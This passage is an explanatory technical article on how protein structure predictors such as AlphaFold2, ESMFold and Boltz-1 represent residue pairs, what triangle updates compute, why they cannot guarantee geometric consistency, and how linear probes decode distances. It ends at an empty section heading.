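# Probing pair representations and triangle updates in protein structure predictors

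## What a structure predictor keeps for each pair of residues

Protein structure predictors are neural networks that take a protein's amino acid sequence and output the three-dimensional positions of its atoms. The best known is DeepMind's AlphaFold2. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports its results in the 2020 round of CASP, a biennial blind test of such methods. Its predicted backbones had a median error of 0.96 Å (one ångström, Å, is a ten-millionth of a millimetre), against 2.8 Å for the next best entry. OpenFold, ESMFold and Boltz-1 are openly available networks with related designs. All four networks keep a vector for every pair of amino acids in the chain, alongside the vectors for single amino acids, and refine it over dozens of steps. The refinement includes operations that pass information around triangles of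 amino acids, which are commonly said to make the network's internal distances geometrically consistent. Most studies of what the pair vectors hold in trained networks date from late 2025 and 2026.

### From a chain to a map of distances

A protein is a chain of amino acids, each called a residue. All residues share the same backbone atoms and differ in their side chains. Researchers usually represent a residue's position by its central backbone carbon, the alpha carbon (Cα). The distances between all pairs of alpha carbons form a square table called the distance map. Two residues are in contact if their distance is below a set cutoff, often 8 Å.

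A short fragment will serve as an example throughout. Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Two Stages of Folding*, print a stretch of protein that contains the twelve residues SWTWENGKWTWK, in the standard one-letter code (S is serine, W tryptophan, T threonine, E glutamate, N asparagine, G glycine, K lysine). It folds back on itself:

```
strand 1    S1 – W2  – T3  – W4 – E5 – N6

|
strand 2   K12 – W11 – T10 – W9 – K8 – G7
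```

This shape is a beta hairpin. Its two arms are beta strands, stretches in which the chain is almost fully extended, and a tight turn at N6 and G7 joins them. Hydrogen bonds between the backbones hold the arms together, and side chains can help, since the negatively charged E5 faces the positively charged K8. Residues W2 and W11 are nine steps apart along the chain but only about 5.5 Å apart in space. If the same twelve residues formed an alpha helix, a coil that rises about 1.5 Å per residue, W2 and W11 would be about 13.5 Å apart, so one entry of the distance map is enough to distinguish the two folds.

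The strands of a hairpin are antiparallel, meaning they run in opposite directions. In the fragment, the position numbers of facing residues add up to 13, so their contacts form a line perpendicular to the map's main diagonal. When two strands run in the same direction, the position numbers of facing residues differ by a constant, so the line is parallel to the diagonal. A helix appears as a narrow band next to the diagonal because each residue is close to the ones three and four positions later. A structure and its mirror image have the same distance map, so the map doesn't determine handedness. AlphaFold2 learns handedness mainly from the loss on its final coordinates, according to Jumper and colleagues.

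Earlier predictors output such maps for other software to use. The first AlphaFold predicted distances between residues, which give more information about a structure than contacts do, and a separate optimisation then turned them into coordinates (Senior, 2020). AlphaFold2 moved the table of pairs inside the network and replaced each entry with a vector.

### One sequence through AlphaFold2

AlphaFold2 first searches databases for evolutionary relatives of the input protein. It lines them up in a multiple sequence alignment (MSA), with one row per sequence and one column per residue position. The alignment provides evolutionary evidence of which residues are in contact. If E5 mutates in some relatives and K8 tends to mutate along with it, the two positions probably touch.

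The network builds two arrays from these inputs. One holds a vector of 256 numbers for each cell of the alignment. The other is the pair representation, written $z$, which holds a vector $z_{ij}$ of 128 numbers for every ordered pair of residues $i$ and $j$, so $z_{2,11}$ and $z_{11,2}$ are separate vectors. At the start, $z_{ij}$ encodes little more than the two residues' amino acid types and their separation along the chain, plus whatever the network takes from known structures of related proteins (templates). $z$ has 144 vectors for the fragment alone and 10,000 vectors (1.28 million numbers) for a protein of 100 residues.

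Both arrays then pass through the folding trunk, which AlphaFold2 calls the Evoformer. It is a stack of 48 blocks with the same layout but separate weights. Hayes and Krishnan (2025) set out the order of operations in *Quantifying the Role of OpenFold Components in Protein Structure Prediction*:

1. Row attention lets the residues within each aligned sequence exchange information. (Attention is an operation in which each element takes a weighted average over others, with weights the network computes from their content.)
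2. Column attention does the same across sequences, at one residue position at a time.
3. The MSA transition, a small feed-forward network, processes each alignment vector by itself.
4. The outer product mean carries information from the alignment into the pairs. For each $i$ and $j$ it multiplies features of column $i$ with features of column $j$, averages over all sequences, and adds the result to $z_{ij}$. Mutations that occur together show up in this average.
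5. Two triangle multiplicative updates change each $z_{ij}$ using the vectors that link $i$ and $j$ to every third residue $k$.
6. Two triangle attention operations let a pair draw on other pairs that share one of its residues.
7. The pair transition, another small feed-forward network, processes each $z_{ij}$ by itself.

Each operation adds its output to what was already in the array, so the vectors accumulate changes from block to block. (The text of Hayes and Krishnan swaps the descriptions of row and column attention. The names here follow AlphaFold2's layout.)

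Information also flows from the pairs back to the residues, inside the first step. Row attention computes a score for how much residue $i$ should draw on residue $j$, and the pair representation shifts that score:

$$\mathrm{score}(i,j) = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + b(z_{ij})$$

Here $q_i$ and $k_j$ are vectors with $d$ entries each, computed from the two residues. A linear map computes the single number $b(z_{ij})$ from the pair vector. Several attention heads run in parallel, each with its own $q$, $k$ and $b$. If $z_{2,11}$ yields a large positive number, W2 and W11 exchange more information, whatever their own vectors contain. The term $b(z_{ij})$ is the pair-to-sequence pathway, and the outer product mean is the sequence-to-pair pathway.

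Within the block, only the triangle operations let one pair's vector act directly on another's. A pair such as $z_{2,11}$ can also affect other pairs indirectly by biasing row attention, which changes the alignment vectors, and the outer product mean then carries that change into other pairs. Removing the triangle operations from AlphaFold2 therefore doesn't isolate the pairs from one another, which affects how experiments that remove them should be interpreted.

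Jumper and colleagues write that a table of pairs can describe a single 3D structure only if it meets many constraints, including the triangle inequality (no side of a triangle is longer than the other two combined). If W2 lies 5.5 Å from W11, and W11 lies 3.8 Å from K12, then W2 and K12 can be at most 9.3 Å apart. They say this requirement "inspired" the design of the operations. Hayes and Krishnan make a stronger claim, calling the operations "designed to enforce the triangle inequality". Both statements describe the design and are not measurements of what the trained operations do.

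After the last block, the structure module computes coordinates from the pair representation and a single representation, which holds one vector of 384 numbers per residue. The network projects the single representation from the alignment's first row, which is the row for the input protein. The module treats each residue as a free-floating rigid body, places them all at the origin, and moves and rotates them over eight rounds. In each round, its attention uses the pair vectors both in the scores and in the content that residues pass on. Jumper and colleagues call this the primary way the pair representation controls the structure.

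OpenFold (Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, 2024) reproduces AlphaFold2's architecture without changing its computations, so it needs no separate description. Either system's code can run the other's weights. Hayes and Krishnan ran OpenFold with AlphaFold2's weights, so their results are in effect results about AlphaFold2.

### The same sequence through ESMFold and Boltz-1

ESMFold takes its input from ESM-2 instead of an alignment. ESM-2 is a language model with three billion parameters that learned to fill in masked residues in protein sequences, and in doing so picked up much of what an alignment would show. ESMFold mixes the outputs of ESM-2's layers with learned weights and projects the mixture to a vector of 1,024 numbers per residue. These vectors form the single representation, which ESMFold carries through the whole trunk. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Structure, Not Sequence*,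 found that 0.90 of the mixing weight falls on ESM-2's final layer.

In Meta's published source code, each entry $z_{ij}$ of the pair representation starts as a learned vector that depends only on the offset between $i$ and $j along the chain, and all offsets beyond 32 share one vector in each direction. On the first pass, $z_{2,11}$ of the fragment therefore starts with the same value as for any other two residues nine places apart, in any protein. Everything specific to this protein has to come in through the sequence-to-pair pathway.

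Each of ESMFold's 48 blocks first updates the single representation, by attention with the same kind of pair bias and then a feed-forward network. It then builds features for each pair from the two residues' vectors $s_i$ and $s_j$:

$$\phi_{ij} = [\,u_i \odot v_j \; ; \; u_i - v_j\,], \qquad u_i = W_u s_i, \quad v_j = W_v s_j$$

The first half multiplies the two projected vectors entry by entry, and the second half subtracts them. If one entry of $u$ and $v$ stood for electric charge, with +1 for lysine and −1 for glutamate, the product would be −1 for E5 and K8 and +1 for two lysines, so its sign would separate attraction from repulsion. A linear map adds these features to $z_{ij}$, which then goes through triangle multiplicative updates, triangle attention and a feed-forward network, as in AlphaFold2. The structure module also follows AlphaFold2's.

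Boltz-1, a model of AlphaFold3's generation, processes its alignment in a short module before the main trunk, a stack of 48 blocks called the Pairformer. Lu and colleagues point out that the single representation updates the pair representation only in the alignment module. In the Pairformer, the pair representation still biases attention between residues, but the single representation does not update it in return. The Pairformer therefore lacks the indirect route between pairs that exists in AlphaFold2 and ESMFold, so within a pass through its blocks, one pair's vector can affect another's only through the triangle operations.

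| | AlphaFold2 and OpenFold | ESMFold | Boltz-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary information | alignment | ESM-2 embedding | alignment |
| Trunk | 48 Evoformer blocks | 48 folding blocks | alignment module, then 48 Pairformer blocks |
| Sequence-to-pair pathway | every block | every block | alignment module only |
| Pair-to-sequence pathway | every block | every block | every Pairformer block |
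| Source of coordinates | structure module | structure module | diffusion module |

### Recycling

These networks usually run their trunk more than once on the same protein. Each new pass adds the previous pass's single and pair representations to the original input, along with the distances in the structure just predicted, sorted into 15 bins. This procedure is called recycling. The AlphaFold2 paper analyzed four passes through 48 blocks, which gave 192 successive states of one prediction. Meta's code also makes four passes by default.

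Recycling complicates block-by-block study of the trunk because the first block of a second pass already receives a nearly complete distance map, so "early" no longer means "before the structure is known". Lu and colleagues switch recycling off for this reason, as do Khire, Manikandan and colleagues (2026) in *Match and Correct*, a study of OpenFold. The effect of switching it off seems to depend on protein length. When Lu and colleagues varied the number of passes in ESMFold, predictions for proteins under 100 residues had mostly settled after one recycle, while those for longer proteins kept changing. Liu and colleagues, however, report that ESMFold's internal representations hardly depend on the number of recycles. Both can be true if small internal changes add up to visible shifts in a long chain, but results from a single pass may not fully apply to large proteins.

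### The distogram head

The main training signal for AlphaFold2 compares predicted with true atom positions. A second one acts on the pair representation itself. A single linear layer, the distogram head, takes the pair vectors from the last block and outputs a probability for each of a series of distance ranges. In AlphaFold2 there are 64 bins from 2 to 22 Å, and the last one also takes in everything further away:

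$$p_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W(z_{ij} + z_{ji}) + b\big), \qquad L = -\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\sum_{m} y_{ij}^{m} \log p_{ij}^{m}$$

The softmax turns the layer's outputs into probabilities. $N$ is the number of residues, and $y_{ij}^{m}$ is 1 if bin $m$ contains the true distance and 0 otherwise. The cross-entropy loss $L$ is small when the network puts high probability on the right bin. A copy of ESMFold's code on Hugging Face shows that it has the same kind of head, also a single linear layer. Boltz-1 has this kind of head too.

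Training thus forces the final pair vectors into a form from which a linear layer can read distances, so a linear probe trained on the last block is almost certain to recover them. Its success mostly reflects the training objective, even though the two tasks differ slightly. The head predicts distances between beta carbons, the first atoms of the side chains, while most probes predict distances between alpha carbons. Training also does not reward the head for distinguishing 30 Å from 60 Å.

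No distogram loss applies directly to earlier blocks, such as block 10, so whether distances are already readable there and how that changes with depth are open empirical questions. Whether the network uses those distances to build the structure is also open. The distogram head is a side branch, and the coordinates come from the structure module, so a network could in principle store distances that only the head uses and build its structure from something else in the same vectors.

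### Four scores and four kinds of evidence

A few scores recur in the studies. R² is the share of the variation in a quantity, such as distance, that a prediction accounts for. It is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the mean. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen positive case, such as a contact, above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The TM-score compares two whole structures after superimposing them. It runs from 0 to 1, and values above 0.5 usually mean the structures have the same overall fold. lDDT measures the share of distances between nearby atoms in the true structure that the prediction reproduces within set tolerances, and it needs no superposition.

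R² can be misleading for pair vectors because residues close together in the chain are also close in space. Even ESMFold's starting vectors, which encode only chain offset, should give an R² above zero for distance. AUROC can also be misleading. Because contacts are rare, a score can rank them well on average even when most of its highest-ranked pairs are not contacts.

The studies also differ in what they can establish. To test whether distance is readable, Khire and colleagues freeze OpenFold and train a probe to predict distances in the final structure from the pair vectors at each block. If the probe predicts about 5.5 Å for W2 and W11 at block 20, the information is present in a form this probe can extract, but that does not show that any later operation extracts it. A failed probe does not prove the information is absent either, since, as Khire and colleagues acknowledge, information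 about one pair may be spread over the vectors of others. Liu and colleagues also study what is readable, but they train sparse autoencoders on ESMFold's trunk, which learn features from the activations instead of targeting distance from the start.

Attention maps show which residues or pairs draw on which others. If W2 puts most of its weight on W11 in one head, that head can pass information from W11 to W2. The weights don't show what that information is or whether the prediction would change without it.

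To test whether a trained network needs a component, Hayes and Krishnan bypass it in all 48 blocks and compare the TM-score before and after. If the hairpin disappears without triangle attention, the network depended on that operation, but the test doesn't show why. Triangle attention may have kept distances consistent, or it may have done something unrelated that later blocks used. Bypassing a component also gives later blocks inputs unlike any in training, which can make the component look more important than it is.

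Showing that the network uses this information is hardest, because it requires changing the representation itself. Lu and colleagues copy pair vectors from a protein with a hairpin into one with a helix, or push the vectors along a direction that a probe associates with shorter distance, and check whether the predicted structure changes to match. If moving $z_{2,11}$ and its neighbours in that direction brings the two strands together, the later parts of the network respond to what the probe was reading. The size of the push still matters, and they report that some of their interventions produced colliding atoms or broken chains.

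## What a triangle update computes and what it cannot guarantee

Jumper and colleagues call the geometric idea behind the triangle operations an "intuition". They also had a more practical reason for the multiplicative update, which they first developed to replace triangle attention with a more symmetric operation that needed less computation. They found that networks with both operations were more accurate than networks with only one.

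Later accounts vary in how much they claim. Khire and colleagues write that the operations were meant to "encourage" consistency, and add that they know of no earlier test on the representations themselves. Ouyang-Zhang, Murugan and colleagues (2025), in *Triangle Multiplication is All You Need for Biomolecular Structure Representations*, describe the operations as "intuitively enabling the model to learn to follow geometric constraints". Hayes and Krishnan use the stronger phrase "designed to enforce". The web tutorial *Inside AlphaFold2* goes further, omitting the reference to design in its heading "Triangular updates enforce geometric consistency". The claims haven't grown steadily stronger over time, since Khire and colleagues wrote after Hayes and Krishnan. The formulas contain no step that rejects or repairs inconsistent distances, though anyone who knows only the stronger versions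 would expect one.

### The multiplicative update

Jumper and colleagues specify two multiplicative updates in their supplement, one for "outgoing" and one for "incoming" edges. The outgoing update changes every pair vector $z_{ij}$ as follows.

1. Layer normalisation shifts and rescales the 128 entries of each pair vector to mean 0 and variance 1, then applies a learned scale and offset to each entry. Call the result $\hat z_{ij}$.
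2. Two gated projections turn $\hat z_{ij}$ into vectors $a_{ij}$ and $b_{ij}$. Each is a linear map of $\hat z_{ij}$, multiplied entry by entry by a gate with values between 0 and 1.
3. For each pair $i,j$, the update multiplies $a_{ik}$ and $b_{jk}$ entry by entry and sums the products over every residue $k$.
4. A second layer normalisation and a linear map process the sum.
5. An output gate, computed from $\hat z_{ij}$, scales each entry of the result by a factor between 0 and 1.
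6. The network adds the result to the old $z_{ij}$.

With the constant offsets of the linear maps left out, the steps are:

$$a_{ij} = \sigma(G_a \hat z_{ij}) \odot P_a \hat z_{ij}, \qquad b_{ij} = \sigma(G_b \hat z_{ij}) \odot P_b \hat z_{ij}$$

$$m_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{N} a_{ik} \odot b_{jk}, \qquad z_{ij} \leftarrow z_{ij} + \sigma(G_o \hat z_{ij}) \odot P_o\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(m_{ij})$$

The matrices $G$ and $P$ hold learned weights, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function that produces the gates, and $\odot$ is multiplication entry by entry.

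For the pair W2 and W11 in the hairpin, with T10 as the third residue, the outgoing update multiplies features of $z_{2,10}$ by features of $z_{11,10}$. If each pair vector is drawn as an arrow from its first residue to its second, these arrows go out from W2 and W11 to T10, which is why the update is called outgoing. The incoming update has its own weights and sums $a_{ki} \odot b_{kj}$, so it uses $z_{10,2}$ and $z_{10,11}$, whose arrows go from T10 to W2 and W11.

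*The Annotated AlphaFold2* (Hayduk, 2026) walks through a compact reimplementation that shows the order of these steps. The outgoing update adds its output to $z$ before the incoming update runs, so the incoming update reads vectors that have already changed. But within either update, all pairs change at once, and each one uses only the old values of the others.

The sum over $k$ is a matrix product in each channel, meaning each position in the vectors. If $A$ and $B$ are the $N \times N$ matrices of one channel's values of $a_{ij}$ and $b_{ij}$, the outgoing sum is $AB^\top$ and the incoming sum is $A^\top B$. This step does not mix channels, but the linear maps before and after it do.

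### A soft minimum over detours

These formulas could help with the triangle inequality, given suitable weights. Suppose one channel of $z_{ij}$ holds $e^{-\beta d_{ij}}$, where $d_{ij}$ is the network's current estimate of the distance and $\beta$ is a positive constant. Suppose also that the gates are open, that $a$ and $b$ both pass this channel on unchanged, and that the layer normalisations do nothing. The sum is then

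$$m_{ij} = \sum_k e^{-\beta d_{ik}}\, e^{-\beta d_{jk}} = \sum_k e^{-\beta (d_{ik} + d_{jk})}$$

Each exponent contains the length of a detour from $i$ to $j$ by way of $k$. The triangle inequality requires $d_{ij}$ to be no longer than the shortest detour, and short detours dominate the sum because the exponential falls so quickly. Converting the sum back to a distance gives a soft minimum of the detour lengths:

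$$D_{ij} = -\frac{1}{\beta} \ln \sum_k e^{-\beta (d_{ik} + d_{jk})}$$

Suppose $\beta = 1$ per Å and there are two intermediaries, one 4 and 5 Å from the two residues and the other 6 and 8 Å from them. The detours are then 9 and 14 Å long. Their terms are $e^{-9} \approx 0.0001234$ and $e^{-14} \approx 0.0000008$, so the longer detour contributes less than 1% of the sum, and $D_{ij} \approx 8.99$ Å.

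The network wouldn't have to compute the logarithm, because the sum is already encoded the same way as the input. Adding it to the old vector would update the estimate roughly correctly. If the old estimate for $i$ and $j$ was 12 Å, which the 9 Å detour rules out, the channel would change from $e^{-12}$ to about $e^{-8.95}$, so the estimate would fall to 8.95 Å. An old estimate of 6 Å, which is compatible with both detours, would fall only to 5.95 Å. Repeated over many blocks, this would be a soft version of a shortest-path algorithm.

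The inequality also means that $d_{ij}$ cannot be smaller than the difference between $d_{ik}$ and $d_{jk}$. If $a$ carried $e^{+\beta d}$ and $b$ carried $e^{-\beta d}$, the sum would give a soft maximum of $d_{ik} - d_{jk}$ over all $k$, so another channel could estimate this lower limit.

The construction has weaknesses that learned weights would have to correct:

- The soft minimum lies below the shortest detour, by up to $\ln N / \beta$ when $N$ detours are about equally short. For 100 residues and $\beta = 1$ per Å that is 4.6 Å, so the result is only approximately an upper bound on the true distance. Raising $\beta$ to 5 per Å reduces the error to 0.9 Å, but a distance of 20 Å then becomes $e^{-100}$, which is below the normal range of single-precision numbers.
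- The sum includes $k = i$ and $k = j$. If the channel holds a distance of 0 from each residue to itself, these two terms each add another copy of $e^{-\beta d_{ij}}$. Together with the old value, that at least triples the channel and shortens a correct estimate by at least 1.1 Å per update at $\beta = 1$ per Å. The network could avoid this by setting the channel to zero for $i = j$.
- Layer normalisation removes any factor common to all channels. A distance coded as the size of $m_{ij}$ would survive only relative to other channels, for instance one that holds a constant.

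The hand-chosen weights in this example show that the formula can express such a rule, but no published study appears to have extracted this or any other explicit distance rule from the weights of a trained network.

The closest evidence comes from Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues, who trained Pairmixer, a variant of Boltz-1 that keeps the multiplicative updates and drops triangle attention. They then deleted terms from the sum over $k$ at prediction time. When they masked the shortest 75% of the pair vectors in each row, accuracy barely changed, even though at most a quarter of the terms remained for any pair, since a term survives only if both of its pair vectors do. Random masking did much more damage. Accuracy fell quickly once the masking rate passed 25%, even though a random rate of 50% still leaves a quarter of the terms on average. So the trained update relies on a small part of the sum,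 which the lengths of the pair vectors largely identify.

A soft minimum would behave this way if the pairs on short detours had long vectors, but so would many other computations in which a few large entries dominate. The experiment doesn't show what the surviving terms encode. Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues also kept only terms in which $k$ was within a set number of positions of both $i$ and $j$. Accuracy began to fall at a window of 512 and dropped substantially at 256. They infer from this that the update handles sparse, long-range interactions. But with a window of 256, a pair more than 512 positions apart has no eligible $k$, so part of the loss may come from pairs that received no triangle information.

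### Triangle attention

Triangle attention also combines three residues, but it chooses among the intermediaries instead of summing over them. The version around the starting node updates $z_{ij}$ by attending to the other pairs that start at $i$. For one attention head, the weights and the output are

$$w_{ijk} = \mathrm{softmax}_k\!\left(\frac{q_{ij} \cdot \kappa_{ik}}{\sqrt{c}} + t_{jk}\right), \qquad o_{ij} = g_{ij} \odot \sum_k w_{ijk}\, v_{ik}$$

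After a layer normalisation, linear maps compute the query $q$, the key $\kappa$, the value $v$ and the scalar $t$ from the pair vectors. Each query has $c$ entries. The gate $g_{ij}$ has entries between 0 and 1. A final linear map combines the heads, and the network adds the result to $z_{ij}$.

For W2 and W11, the query comes from $z_{2,11}$, and the keys and values come from row 2 of the table, $z_{2,1}$ through $z_{2,12}$. Without the term $t_{jk}$, this would be ordinary attention within a row, and the pair between W11 and the triangle's third residue would not affect the update. Jumper and colleagues added the term to include this "missing edge". *TurboPairFormer* (Ran, Lowman and colleagues, 2026) describes the same operation as one attention slice per residue, with all slices sharing a single table of biases.

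The version around the ending node works on columns. It attends from $z_{ij}$ to the pairs $z_{kj}$ that end at $j$, with a bias from $z_{ki}$, so $z_{2,11}$ draws on $z_{1,11}$, $z_{2,11}$ and the rest of column 11.

In the starting-node version of triangle attention, $z_{ik}$ supplies the content and $z_{jk}$ only shifts the attention weights, by one number per head. In the multiplicative update, both sides of the detour supply content, and the update multiplies them. Triangle attention's weights add up to 1, so its output is a weighted average over intermediaries and doesn't grow with their number.

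Attention could therefore limit distances in another way. Suppose a channel holds the distance, and the score for each $k$ is $-\beta(d_{ik} + d_{jk})$. The starting-node version then returns a weighted average of the detours' first legs, and the ending-node version returns a weighted average of their second legs, both with most of the weight on the shortest detour. For the detours of 9 and 14 Å and $\beta = 1$ per Å, the two averages add up to 9.03 Å. If the input distances are correct, no detour is shorter than the true distance, so a weighted average of detours can't be either. The soft minimum in the multiplicative update can be. These weights are hand-picked too, and only experiments can show whether trained heads do anything similar.

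### Cost

Both operations run over every combination of $i$, $j$ and $k$, so the computation they need grows with the cube of the number of residues. Ran and colleagues note that doubling the length makes triangle attention take eight times as much computation. Memory can also be a problem, because a protein of 1,000 residues has a billion attention weights per head, although specialised code avoids storing them all at once.

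Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues count the arithmetic operations in one block for a chain of length $L$ with $C$ channels per pair:

| | Combining triangles | Linear maps |
|---|---|---|
| Two multiplicative updates | $4L^3C$ | $24L^2C^2$ |
| Two triangle attention operations | $8L^3C$ | $20L^2C^2$ |

The cubic terms become important for large proteins and complexes. With 128 channels, they require more computation than the linear maps above 320 residues in triangle attention and above 768 in the multiplicative updates. At 100 residues, they make up only about 18% of the total in the table. Pairmixer, which also drops the updates to the single representation, took 21 seconds for 512 tokens, while Boltz-1 took 34 (a token is a residue, a nucleotide or an atom of a small molecule). For 2,048 tokens, the times were about 250 and 1,000 seconds, respectively.

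### Why the inequality can still fail

Suppose the pair vectors encode 5.5 Å between W2 and W11, 3.8 Å between W11 and K12, and 12 Å between W2 and K12. The last distance is 2.7 Å longer than the triangle inequality allows. If the output gates are closed or the output map $P_o$ is zero, the multiplicative update adds nothing and the violation remains. If $P_o$ has the opposite sign from the one required for the soft minimum, the update makes the distance even longer. The formula allows all of these weights, so any tendency towards consistency has to come from training.

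Even an ideal update may not remove every violation in one round. Suppose four points lie in a row, with 4 Å between neighbours and estimates of 20 Å for every other pair. An exact rule replaces each estimate with the shortest detour through a third point whenever that detour is shorter. After one round, the distances from point 1 to point 3 and from point 2 to point 4 are 8 Å. The distance from point 1 to point 4 is still 20 Å, because each detour between them included another estimate of 20 Å. The triangle of points 1, 2 and 4 now has sides of 4, 8 and 20 Å, which violates the triangle inequality by 8 Å. A second round removes this violation by shortening the distance from point 1 to point 4 to 12 Å.

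The inequality applies to distances, and a pair vector is a list of 128 numbers that represents a distance only through some decoder. The distogram head produces a separate probability distribution for each pair, and the most likely distances can contradict one another even when the network's uncertainty is reasonable. Suppose a network considers three arrangements of residues A, B and C equally likely, with these distances in Å:

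| Arrangement | A to B | B to C | A to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 18 | 20 |
| 2 | 18 | 4 | 20 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Most likely value for each pair | 4 | 4 | 20 |

Each arrangement satisfies the triangle inequality, but the most likely values of the three distances violate it by 12 Å. The average distances (8.7, 8.7 and 15.3 Å) satisfy it, because averaging preserves an inequality that holds in every arrangement. The number of violations can therefore depend on how the decoder summarises uncertainty.

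Training pushes the network toward the true distances, which always satisfy the triangle inequality, so violations can shrink without any mechanism specific to triangles. If every decoded distance is within 0.5 Å of its true value, no violation can exceed 1.5 Å, whatever operations produced the distances. Fewer violations in later blocks are therefore weak evidence that the triangle operations correct them. Khire and colleagues find violations in distances decoded from OpenFold's trunk, and the number of violations does not fall steadily with depth.

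The final prediction doesn't depend on a perfectly consistent table either. The structure module outputs coordinates, and distances between points in space always satisfy the triangle inequality, so the module could resolve some contradictions by itself.

### Why satisfying every triangle is not enough

A table of distances can satisfy the triangle inequality for every three points and still describe no possible structure. For example, a table could list points A, B and C as 2 apart from each other and a fourth point O as 1 from each of them. Triangle ABC has sides 2, 2 and 2, and the other three triangles have sides 1, 1 and 2, which the inequality just allows.

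Because the distances from O to A and from O to B add up to the distance from A to B, O must be the midpoint between A and B. But that midpoint is $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$ from C, not 1, so the four points cannot fit in a Euclidean space of any dimension. A point equally far from A, B and C must be at least $2/\sqrt{3} \approx 1.15$ from each. Any shared distance from 1 to just below that limit satisfies every triangle inequality but is still impossible.

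The full condition uses the Gram matrix, which is the table of dot products between the points' position vectors. Choosing one point O as the origin, the distances determine it:

$$G_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(d_{Oi}^2 + d_{Oj}^2 - d_{ij}^2\right)$$

A symmetric table of distances with zeros on the diagonal comes from points in three-dimensional space exactly when $G$ is positive semidefinite and has rank at most 3. Positive semidefinite means $G$ has no negative eigenvalues, or equivalently that $x^\top G x \ge 0$ for every vector $x$. For points in space, $x^\top G x$ is the squared length of a weighted sum of their position vectors, so it can't be negative. The rank is the number of dimensions the points need.

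For the impossible example,

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 & -1 \\ -1 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

with eigenvalues 2, 2 and −1. Taking $x = (1,1,1)$ gives $x^\top G x = -3$, so the sum of the three position vectors would have a squared length of −3.

The rank condition excludes some distance tables that the eigenvalue condition allows. Five points that are all the same distance apart form only equilateral triangles, and their Gram matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Its rank is 4, so the points fit in four dimensions but not in three.

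The full condition leaves a protein's distances far less freedom than their number suggests. The 12 residues of the hairpin have 66 distances between them, but 30 numbers fix its shape, ignoring position and orientation. For 100 residues, there are 4,950 distances and 294 such numbers. A triangle test checks only three points at a time, so it misses the impossible centre, which appears only with four points, and the equidistant set, which appears only with five. A low count of triangle violations therefore cannot establish that the distances fit together in space. The network could still learn the full condition, because successive updates can combine information about more than three residues.

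With other weights, the same matrix product could help satisfy the Gram condition. If a channel held $G$ and both projections passed it on unchanged, the sum over $k$ would be $G^2$, whose eigenvalues are the squares of those of $G$. Eigenvalues of 10, 8, 6 and an erroneous −1 would become 100, 64, 36 and 1, so the error would lose its negative sign and shrink from a tenth of the largest eigenvalue to a hundredth. The ratios among the three real eigenvalues would also change, and later steps would have to undo that change. The formula is therefore no more specific to the triangle inequality than to other rules that combine pairs through a third point.

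Khire and colleagues use the Gram condition indirectly when they turn decoded distances into structures by multidimensional scaling. The classical form of this method computes a Gram matrix from the distances, keeps the three largest eigenvalues and builds coordinates from them. Discarding the other eigenvalues removes much of the inconsistency, so a good reconstructed structure can come from inconsistent distances.

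### What triangle updates can distinguish

A related question in the theory of graph neural networks is which inputs such an update can tell apart. Researchers usually measure this against a family of procedures called Weisfeiler-Leman tests. The simplest one gives every node of a graph the same colour, then repeatedly recolours each node according to its own colour and the colours of its neighbours. If two graphs end up with different colour counts, they are different graphs. However, the test cannot distinguish a ring of six nodes from two separate rings of three, because every node in both has two neighbours.

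A stronger version, the folklore test on pairs (2-FWL), colours ordered pairs of nodes. The new colour of a pair $(i,j)$ depends on its old colour and on the collection of colour pairs for $(i,l)$ and $(l,j)$ over all $l$. This separates the two graphs in one round, because two connected nodes have a common neighbour in a ring of three but not in a ring of six.

The recolouring rule has the same triangular shape as AlphaFold2's updates. *Systematic Generalization with Edge Transformers* (2021) introduced the Edge Transformer, a network of this kind, outside protein research. It keeps a vector for every pair of nodes and updates each vector with an attention-weighted mixture of contributions from two connecting edges. *Towards Principled Graph Transformers* (2024) proves that the Edge Transformer has exactly the distinguishing power of the 3-WL test, which is equivalent to 2-FWL. In the proof,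 this power comes from triangular attention.

The theorem doesn't directly cover AlphaFold2, because its triangle attention takes its content from only one of the two edges. But AlphaFold2's multiplicative update can do the counting that the test requires. If a channel of $a$ marks pairs of one colour and the same channel of $b$ marks pairs of another, the sum over $k$ is the number of third residues with that combination. With 128 channels, one update could count every such combination for up to 11 colours, before layer normalisation rescales the counts.

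Distances complicate the comparison with graphs. The textbook chapter *Geometric Graphs* gives two different arrangements of points that networks such as SchNet and DimeNet cannot tell apart, because the distances and angles they use are identical in both. These networks pass messages between neighbouring points, so the example does not show that a network comparing every triangle in a complete table of distances has the same limit.

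These results concern what some choice of weights can distinguish, but training may not find those weights. Even a network that can tell every possible distance table from every impossible one could still produce an impossible one, because the ability to distinguish inputs does not restrict the distances it writes into its pair vectors.

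## Decoding distances and contacts from the pair representation

The triangle formulas allow pair vectors to contain almost anything, so researchers have to measine what they contain in trained networks. The obvious quantity to look for is distance, which a weighted sum of a pair vector's entries predicts fairly well in the later blocks of OpenFold, ESMFold and Boltz-1. Published scores differ considerably, even for the same network and block, probably in part because groups set up their probes differently.

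### How a distance probe works

The simplest probe is a linear formula with one weight for each entry of the pair vector:

$$\hat d_{ij} = w^\top z_{ij} + b$$

Here $\hat d_{ij}$ is the predicted distance between residues $i$ and $j$, $w$ is a list of 128 weights, and $b$ is a constant. Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) use this form in *Mechanisms of AI Protein Folding in ESMFold*, the first version of *Two Stages of Folding*. To fit such a probe, researchers run the trained network on many proteins, store the pair vectors after a given block, and choose the $w$ and $b$ that minimize the squared error. The network's weights stay fixed. Each block gets its own $w$ and $b$, so the method works even if block 10 and block 40 encode distance along different directions.

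Khire and colleagues concatenate $z_{ij}$ and $z_{ji}$ into a single 256-number input for their probe. The distogram head adds the same two vectors, so the probe has access to everything the head uses. A probe on $z_{ij}$ alone would miss any information that is only in $z_{ji}$.

### Choices that change what a score means

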